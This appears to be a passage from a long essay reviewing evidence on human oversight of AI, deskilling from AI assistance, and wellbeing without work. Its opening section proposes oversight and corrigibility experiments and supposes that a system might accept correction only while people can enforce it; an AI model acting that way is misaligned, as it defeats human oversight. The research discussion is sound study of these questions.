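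### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers could test human oversight by giving people a series of AI systems, each further ahead of them than the last. They could plant serious errors in some of the systems' recommendations and count how many the overseers catch with the best tools available. If people kept catching most of them, Rost's conclusions would be too pessimistic. If the share they caught fell sharply at some point, governments would know roughly how capable a system can be before delegating decisions to it means giving up control of them. The same experiment could show whether auditors, courts and rival systems miss the same errors, which would test the claim that checks fail together.

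Corrigibility needs a different test, in which a system has good evidence that people are making a mistake and has the means to ignore them. Accepting a shutdown that it already judges to be right is very little evidence that a system is corrigible. Cities could also hold drills, switching off their AI systems for a week to see what stops working.

Experiments of this kind can only test systems available at the time, and a system that accepts correction while people can enforce it may behave differently once they cannot. The evidence could therefore justify giving machines more power one step at a time, as long as people could still reverse the previous step. It would be much less useful if superintelligence arrived in a single jump.

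## Evidence on skill and judgement when machines help

People can take a task back from a machine only if someone can still do it, and they will want to only if they can tell that the machine is doing it badly. Relying on machines could weaken both abilities, an effect researchers call *deskilling*.

Some deskilling is harmless. Hardly anyone can navigate by the stars any more, and people with GPS rarely miss it. *Who's in Charge?*, the study of conversations with Claude, uses this example to distinguish losing a skill from losing control of one's life. By its definition, deskilling disempowers people only if they needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. People living under a benevolent system would also need the ability to notice its mistakes, object to them and, if necessary, take over.

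### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients tend to prevent more cancers, so hospitals use this share, the *adenoma detection rate*, to measure quality. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

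In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how using AI during colonoscopies affects doctors' performance when they work without it. They used records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021. The clinics switched the system on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. Each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

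When the doctors used the AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was better than when they worked without it but no better than before they had ever used it. Earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefits of AI, if their unaided doctors had become less careful because they also used AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors come to depend on the marks and pay less attention when there are none.

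The clinics did not introduce AI at random, and other things changed around the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, though the fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Detection rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which may partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The doctors also found about as many *advanced* adenomas as before, so it is unclear whether the fall harmed any patients.

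### When the AI goes away

A more recent trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

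| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse once it was gone. But the trial could have missed a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, and a fall of five points would be nearly as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. They had also gained more than a year of extra practice by then, which could have hidden any harm from the AI.

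Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect wears off when the AI is removed for good. If so, the doctors had stopped concentrating rather than lost a skill. But this doesn't explain the results from a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors there also alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection rates did not fall over three years. The doctors who had been best at the start improved. In a February 2026 reply to critics, the researchers suggested that these doctors might have learned from the AI, though they accepted that the evidence was still mixed.

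Of these three studies, only the Polish one found a loss. Its result is a reason to keep testing how doctors perform without AI, but it does not establish that AI makes experienced doctors worse.

### Two ways of helping with mathematics

The doctors already had the skill that AI might have weakened, but students who use AI may never learn a skill in the first place. The evidence of harm is stronger for students because it comes from a randomised experiment.

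*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tested two AI tutors at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes spent four 90-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the term's mathematics. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints but held back the answer. All of them then took a test without help.

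| Compared with textbooks and notes | Practice problems solved | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | No difference |

GPT Tutor did less harm mainly because students still had to work out the next step themselves. Many students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer. The researchers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions and a teacher-supplied list of common mistakes, whereas GPT Base often made errors. Because the two tools differed in both ways, the experiment can't show exactly how much of the difference in harm came from withholding answers.

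GPT Tutor also helped less than the practice scores suggest. Students who used it solved more than twice as many practice problems as students who used a textbook, but did no better on the test afterwards. They thought they had done better on it than they had. The students who had used GPT Base did not think it had harmed their learning, so they had no reason to change how they used it.

AI help can also teach people a great deal. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17% in mathematics, compared with less than 2% for those who had no help. This can be reconciled with the Turkish results, because AI can be much better than no help and still be worse than studying with the textbooks and notes that the Turkish students without AI had.

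People use mathematics to check whether a loan is a good deal or whether a government's figures add up, and someone who needs a machine for this has to trust the machine. A student could reasonably argue that losing some algebra doesn't matter if ChatGPT is always available, at least for the parts of mathematics most people never use.

### Noticing when the machine is wrong

In skilled work, people often follow bad advice from a machine even when they know the subject well. Some errors are easy to catch without the relevant skill, as when a passenger who can't drive notices that the taxi is heading for the wrong city. If checking were always that easy, people could give up most skills and keep control.

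In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI. When that grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only about 46% of the time. Experience therefore helped people resist bad advice, which suggests that a generation that never learned to read mammograms would be worse at checking a machine's readings.

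Training doctors to use AI may not stop them from following its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a language model's wrong advice misled doctors who had received such training. In another trial, doctors scored 76% on difficult diagnoses with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors can therefore rely on a model too much when it is wrong and too little when it is right. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or weak designs and does not show how large or lasting the harm is.

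In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how well 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. If this is typical, people may keep the physical part of a skill long after they have lost some of the judgement that goes with it. The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation.

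Programmers may have a similar problem. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment in which 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI scored 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so finding errors is one of the skills their engineers most need to keep.

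### Go players after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In a 2023 *PNAS* paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a program stronger than any human to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also became more inventive, and their new moves were better than before.

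Some of this was memorisation. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found in another study of professional games that players improved most in the opening, which is the easiest part to copy from a program. But players can't consult a program during a serious match, so they had learned something. Choi's team also found that players made fewer mistakes and their worst mistakes were less serious. Younger players gained more than older ones.

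Go is almost ideal for learning from a machine. A player can try a move, see at once how the program rates it, and try another. Players must compete in tournaments without the program, so they have a strong reason to understand what it shows them. The Polish doctors had neither advantage, because nobody told them which adenomas they had missed and they could finish the examination without learning anything from the marks. Skill seems to depend on whether people still have to perform the task themselves and find out how well they did, and may depend less on how capable the machine is.

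Some people improved and were still discouraged. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity he could not defeat. Gay gave up her violin for the same reason, though the humanoids were teaching her well.

Go also shows how human skill can help people check a stronger machine. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 out of 15 games. Researchers had trained a second program to look for weaknesses in the first, and Pelrine learned the trick it found and used it without a computer's help. The second program made the weakness easier to find, but Pelrine still had to know Go to exploit it. This gives some support to the hope that people could use AI systems to expose faults in rival systems, provided that some people keep enough skill to understand the findings.

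### Asking a machine what to think

A person could remain good at mathematics and still let a machine decide whom they marry. *Who's in Charge?* is about this kind of reliance, and calls people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that they misjudge the facts, lose touch with their own values or act against those values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead them into thinking the forest is worthless scrub. It could pressure them into putting jobs first when they care more about wildlife. Or it could write a letter to the council that doesn't express their view, and they send it because they are busy.

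The researchers could see only the conversations, so they mainly measured the *potential* for each kind of harm, using Claude to rate conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic, which led the study, reports severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgements in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

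Claude usually made decisions for people because they asked it to, not because it pushed them to give up their judgement. Some users had it write every message to a romantic interest and tell them how many hours to wait before sending the next one. This resembles Danaher's fear that people will stop acting as moral agents, though we can't tell from the study whether these users had ever been more independent.

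Users tended to like conversations with this potential, but their ratings fell below average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly because, like the Turkish students, they did not notice the harm. This is a problem for any rule that lets people rely on a machine as long as they would approve of it on reflection, because the machine may already have distorted what they reflect on.

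These figures count conversations rather than people, so they don't show whether many users have an occasional problem or a few have one every day. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it used Claude to grade conversations with Claude. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a generous test of agreement on a scale with only four levels. The share of troubling conversations appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but this trend comes only from conversations that users chose to rate, and the kinds of people who gave ratings may have changed.

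### Whether assistants help people stay in charge

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested AI models rather than people. They had an AI model write 3,000 messages from imaginary users, sent these to 25 models and had another AI model mark the replies. The test covers six kinds of behaviour that they think support *agency*, which they define as a person's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their actions.

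| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value that the user holds | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement by the user | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer | 33.5% |
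| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become, for example, a user's romantic partner | 33.0% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants, but the changes between generations are more informative. The most recent models in the study were much more likely than older ones to ask clarifying questions. However, the scores of Anthropic's models on social boundaries fell from about 90% in the Claude 3.5 generation to between 12% and 24% in the Claude 4 generation. More capable models therefore do not automatically support people's agency better, and a newer model can lack a good behaviour that the same company had trained into an earlier one.

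Some of the marking is debatable. If a woman asks a model to decide whether she should leave her job, it scores highly only if it hands the decision back to her. That protects her judgement, but she asked for a recommendation, and refusing is a little paternalistic. The test for value manipulation uses eccentric preferences, such as caring a great deal about palindromes, so it may not show how models treat someone's religion or politics. Each test also consists of a single message, while dependence usually develops over months. Sturgeon and colleagues call the tests a diagnostic tool and warn developers not to train models to maximise the scores. The tests did not measure effects on any real person's agency, so nobody knows whether people who use high-scoring models make more of their own decisions.

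### From narrow tools to a benevolent system

The strongest evidence is that people who let a machine do a task for them often learn less about it, and that experienced people may sometimes do it less carefully. These are also the least worrying losses. There is reasonable evidence that people are bad at spotting a machine's mistakes, but much less that using machines makes them worse at it. Shen and Tamkin's experiment comes closest to showing this, but it covered only one short programming task. No study has shown that people who rely on AI become unable to run their own lives or to object when they disagree with it.

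A benevolent system could have larger effects for several reasons. It would help with nearly everything, so people could not keep their judgement sharp in one area while relying on it in another. Children would grow up with it and might never acquire skills that today's doctors and pilots learned before they had AI. It would also make so few mistakes that people would find it very hard to believe it was wrong when it did make one. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people who supervise a reliable machine get little practice at dealing with its failures, although they need more skill than usual when it does fail.

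On the other hand, a benevolent system could be a far better teacher than GPT Tutor. It could give each child the right hint at the right moment, notice when adults were becoming careless, and arrange for them to practise. Go players have learned from machines they have no hope of beating. The harm in Turkey came from a particular design, and a different design removed most of it. But people would have to accept less help than the system could give, and users' ratings of Claude suggest that many would prefer a system that does their thinking for them.

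How much this matters depends on whether the system stays benevolent. If it never failed, people who could no longer check it would lose some understanding and perhaps some pride, but nobody would die in a crash. People have the most to lose if they accept a system's help assuming they can always take back control, but never test whether they still can.

### A longer trial

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work with and without AI in random order. These would help settle the dispute about colonoscopy. Researchers would have to follow people for years, across many kinds of task, to find out whether reliance on AI weakens the abilities that autonomy needs.

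Researchers could offer a capable assistant to schools and workplaces at different times, in random order. Some would get a version that does what people ask, and others a version that gives hints and sets aside one day a week for unaided work. Every year the researchers would test four things separately: how well people did the work alone, how many planted errors they found in the assistant's work, whether they held to a correct objection when the assistant disagreed, and how well they coped when the assistant was switched off without warning.

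If people became worse at the work but still found the errors and stood by their objections, most of their deskilling would matter as little as forgetting how to navigate by the stars. If they lost those abilities too, except when they had the weekly day of practice, a society could have both capable machines and people able to check them by accepting one less convenient day a week. The most troubling result would be people losing the ability to object even with regular practice, because then they could not accept so much help and expect to remain in charge. The trial would need to include young children, since adults who already know how to do something may need only a little practice to keep the ability.

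## Evidence from people who are cared for or need not work

People who kept all their skills might still be worse off under a benevolent system if being looked after made them listless, or if their days felt empty without a living to earn. Many people already live in one of these conditions. Nursing-home staff make most of their residents' daily decisions. Lottery winners and pensioners have money they don't have to work for, while unemployed people have the free time without the money.

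### Choices in a nursing home

The best-known experiment on being cared for took place in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. Langer and Rodin, who reported it in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), suspected that residents were declining partly because they had almost nothing to decide. If so, the decline might be reversible.

The home's administrator gave a different talk on each of two floors. Residents of the fourth floor heard that they were responsible for their own rooms and time, and should complain if they wanted changes. They could choose a houseplant to look after and pick which night to watch a film. Residents of the second floor heard that the staff were responsible for making them happy. They also got a plant and a film, but the nurses watered the plant and the staff chose the film night.

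Three weeks later, nurses rated 93% of the fourth-floor residents as improved and 71% of the second-floor residents as worse. After eighteen months, 7 of the 47 people on the fourth floor had died (15%), compared with 13 of the 44 on the second (30%).

The death rates made the study famous, but Rodin and Langer had made a mistake in the statistical test. In 1978 they published a correction, reporting that the difference was only marginally significant. A gap this large would appear about one time in eleven even if the talks had no effect. Langer has nevertheless continued to tell audiences that residents who looked after a plant tended to live longer. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* reports this claim and a long critique by the psychologist James Coyne, who considers the experiment a product of its time.

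Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments, which is a more serious problem than the arithmetic because a kinder nurse on one floor or an infection on the other could have produced the same results. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51%. Residents on one floor heard about their independence while those on the other heard about their dependence, so the results can't show whether the first talk helped or the second did harm.

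Nobody has repeated the experiment on a large enough scale to settle the matter, but others have tested the idea. In 1983 George Banziger and Sharon Roush gave nursing-home residents bird feeders to look after and reported that the residents became happier and more active. Richard Schulz had published a more careful test in 1976, in which he individually assigned about forty residents of a retirement home to four groups. Students visited one group at times the residents chose, another at times the students announced beforehand, and a third by surprise. The fourth group had no visits. The first two groups did better than the others, but residents who chose the times did no better than those who were told them. So knowing what to expect may have mattered more than having control.

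After the visits ended, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that the residents who had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. This study was also small, but it suggests that a system that gives people control and then takes it away could leave them worse off than if it had never offered it.

There is better evidence that care homes protect people more than they need to. Many homes have used belts and bed rails to stop residents from falling. In 2012 Sascha Köpke and colleagues reported a trial in 36 German nursing homes, half of which trained their staff to use fewer restraints. After six months, 22.6% of residents in those homes were under restraint, compared with 29.1% in the others, with no significant difference in falls or fractures. A benevolent system would presumably remove useless restraints, so the harder cases would be those in which the restraints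 worked.

### A thousand dollars a month

Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, studied a version of basic income with 3,000 low-income adults aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020, two charities paid 1,000 of them, chosen at random, $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40%. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments because its chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks AI may make some form of basic income necessary.

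Most recipients kept working. The larger payment reduced employment by 4.1 percentage points and work by an average of about 1.3 hours a week, mainly because some people were out of work rather than everyone working slightly less. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients earned about $1,800 a year less than they otherwise would have.

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Recipients became more interested in starting a business but did not start significantly more of them, and they did not find better jobs. They also did not spend noticeably more time with friends or family. They spent less time with their boss, which was the only change in whom they spent time with, but it was not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

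Recipients reported greater wellbeing in the first year. By the second year the difference was no longer significant, and by the end they scored slightly below the comparison group, though that could easily be chance. In *Does Income Affect Health?*, Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for stress, which fell a great deal at first and then returned.

People may have got used to the money. In *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, Vivalt considers this a strong possibility but lists several others. The payments began during the pandemic, when cash may have been especially welcome. Incomes rose in both groups, so $1,000 a month made less difference later. People may also have been disappointed that the money did not change their lives more, or have left jobs expecting to find new ones sooner than they did. By contrast, *Impact of Guaranteed Income on Health, Finances,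 and Agency* reports that in a smaller trial in Stockton, California, people who received $500 a month for two years had less mental distress than a comparison group.

Neither trial shows what happens when people no longer need to work. Few households could live on $1,000 a month, and recipients knew when the payments would stop, so anyone who gave up a job was taking a risk. The trials are better evidence about the effects of modestly raising poor people's incomes.

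### Swedish lottery winners

A lottery prize is more secure, because the winner keeps it. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw. They compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts or nothing, so luck alone explains the differences in their prizes.

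An extra $100,000 in lottery winnings after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero. Life satisfaction rose mainly because winners were more satisfied with their finances, and the gain showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. But it was small, about the same as the improvement in wellbeing that Lindqvist and colleagues estimate a person would get from cutting 25 to 40 minutes off a daily commute.

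The Swedish and American results may be compatible, though they seem to conflict. A prize of $100,000 would pay about $6,000 a year for twenty years, so the American payments of $12,000 a year are like a prize of $200,000. By the Swedish estimate, that would raise life satisfaction by only about 0.07 standard deviations, which a study of 3,000 people could easily miss. The Americans were poorer, so each dollar should have mattered more to them, but they saved almost none of the money, whereas many Swedish winners still had much of theirs years later.

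Lottery winners mostly kept their jobs. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) estimates that for every extra dollar of unearned income, a 20-year-old earns 17 cents less over a lifetime and a 60-year-old 4 cents less. This counts against the fear that people would do nothing as soon as they could afford to, at least in a society where nearly everyone they know has a job.

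Some winners received between $1,400 and $7,000 a month for ten to fifty years, which is the closest thing in any of these studies to being provided for. The survey found clear gains only among people who had won a lump sum. This is weak evidence that people prefer a fortune they can control to an allowance, because it was one of only two significant differences in twenty such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one.

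### A town without work

In Marienthal, a factory village near Vienna, people lost their work without gaining any money when the textile mill closed in 1929. Researchers studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, according to *The Marienthal Study* from the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria. By then only one family in five had a member with a regular job. The researchers collected records on 478 families and time sheets from eighty people, among other material (Migrant Knowledge, 2020).

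In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that free time had not made residents more active. Residents borrowed fewer books from the workers' library and read the newspapers less carefully. Once-lively clubs and political groups declined, except those that offered members a financial benefit. One man described part of his morning on his time sheet as "In the meantime, midday comes around".

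Near the end of their stay, Jahoda and colleagues noticed that men crossed the main street more slowly than women and stopped more often, so they hid and timed both with a stopwatch. The women had lost their factory jobs too, but they still had households to run. The researchers concluded that the women were unpaid rather than unemployed. Their days still had structure, and their families would have gone hungry sooner without them.

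Many people on the left had expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel, but most people in Marienthal became resigned. That is discouraging for anyone who, like Jedlička, hopes that people would organise against their own gradual disempowerment.

The town was also desperately poor. When a dog disappeared, its owner no longer reported it, because somebody had probably eaten it. The researchers sorted families by how they were coping and compared their monthly incomes per adult, counting each child as a fraction of an adult. Families they called unbroken had 34 schillings, the resigned had 30, those in despair had 25 and the apathetic had 19. A benevolent system would at least remove poverty as a cause of despair.

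Jahoda later argued that, besides wages, a job gives people a timetable, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, a social position and regular activity. The psychologist David Fryer objected that unemployment harms people mainly through poverty and insecurity, which make it impossible to plan. The Marienthal study cannot settle their disagreement, because the people there lost their wages and the other benefits of work at the same time. The researchers' politics may also have influenced what they looked for. Migrant Knowledge describes many of them as socialists committed to meaningful work, and Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins.

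### Choosing to stop

Retired people are by far the largest group who live without working, and most of them have enough to live on. Retirement doesn't seem to make most of them miserable, which it should do if losing a job's timetable and purpose were as harmful as Jahoda thought. In 2012 Eric Bonsang and Tobias Klein reported that Germans who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with their lives as before, since they liked having more free time but disliked having less money. Those who had to retire because they could not keep or find a job became less satisfied. Esteban Calvo and colleagues found in 2009 that American retirees' happiness depended on whether they felt they had chosen to stop working, and little on whether they stopped suddenly or gradually.

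These results call for some caution. Illness often forces people to retire, and it would lower their satisfaction anyway. Someone who is unhappy in retirement may also be more likely to remember the decision as forced.

The evidence on early retirement and health is mixed, even among studies of people whom a rule change encouraged to stop work early. Andreas Kuhn and colleagues found that Austrian men who left work early because of such a change died somewhat sooner, but women did not. Hans Bloemen and colleagues found that male Dutch civil servants who accepted a generous early retirement offer were less likely to die within five years. The Austrian men mostly left through extended unemployment benefits and the Dutch men through an attractive pension. This fits the idea that how people leave work matters, but the two groups also differed in income and occupation.

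In a 2014 study of status, Clemens Hetschko and colleagues followed Germans who were already unemployed when they reached retirement. The retirees' daily lives hardly changed, because they had no job to leave, but their life satisfaction rose. The most likely explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to have a job, so they no longer felt that they were failing at something. If machines did all the work, nobody would expect anyone to have a job, and this source of misery might disappear.

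### Work compared with money alone

The clearest evidence separating the effects of work from those of income comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. Aid agencies there feed Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who have few opportunities to work. In an experiment published in 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 refugees to three groups. One group did simple paid work for about two months, another received the same money without working, and the third received only a small fee for answering surveys.

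The refugees who worked became less distressed. Those who received the same amount of money without working did not, although it was more than twice their typical savings, so money cannot explain the difference. When asked, 66% of the workers were willing to continue without pay. However, the benefits went mainly to men, and two months of work may feel very different from a lifetime of it. People in the camps also had very little else to do, whereas a benevolent system could offer people far more.

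A second experiment in Marienthal began in 2020, when Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes the old factory village, started offering a job to every resident who had been unemployed for a long time. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that people who took part had more income and security, more structure to their days, more social contact and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Their physical health did not change. The programme was small, and because it paid normal wages, it can't show which benefits came from the work itself. Participation was voluntary, which may have helped.

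The effect of being needed is the hardest to isolate. In Baltimore, researchers randomly assigned 702 older adults either to help in primary schools for about fifteen hours a week or to a comparison group. Over two years, the volunteers felt more strongly than the comparison group that they were contributing something to the next generation. Their help was useful because the teachers were overstretched. If a system could teach every child perfectly, this need would have to be invented, and none of these studies tested whether people would benefit as much from work they knew to be unnecessary.

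The evidence most strongly supports the importance of having enough money and of not losing one's place against one's will. People also seem to benefit from regular activity with others, especially when they have few alternatives. This helps the case made by Danaher and other defenders of a life of leisure, because games, clubs and voluntary projects could provide most of this activity. The evidence is weakest on whether the activity has to be useful, the point on which Yudkowsky and Banks disagree.

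### Neighbours who still work

All of these people lived in societies where others still worked and governed, so the studies could make life under a benevolent system look worse or better than it would be. In a 2003 study of British households, Andrew Clark found that unemployed people, particularly men, suffered less when more of the people around them were also unemployed. If nobody had a job, people might not suffer at all from comparing themselves with those who work.

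However, these people still had roles that a more capable system could take over. A lottery winner who opened a café had customers, and a retired grandmother could look after the children while their parents worked. They were at most in what Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. Pensioners also had decades of work to look back on, and they could vote against a government that cut their pensions. Even nursing-home residents had relatives or inspectors who could overrule the staff. None of the studies shows how people fare when nobody can overrule those who care for them.

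In some respects, the nearest existing experiment is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in some villages about $22 a month for twelve years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after about two years, recipients were not working less overall, though many had moved from wage work to their own businesses. However, the payments are far too small to make work unnecessary.

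In a closer test, researchers would guarantee everyone in several towns a comfortable income for life, since people behave differently when they know the money will stop. They could then randomly assign some towns tasks that other people really depended on, and the rest equally demanding and sociable tasks that residents knew nobody needed. If both groups did equally well over many years, that would mean people need to be occupied but don't need to be useful, so artificial purpose would be enough.

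The second variation would be in how much control residents had over the services that looked after them. In some towns they could change how the services were run or dismiss the provider, and in others they would receive the same services without any say. The researchers would have to keep the quality equal, because otherwise residents who chose badly might be less happy simply because their services were worse. They would also need to follow children born in the towns, who would never have earned a living or expected to, although these children would still know that people elsewhere earned one.
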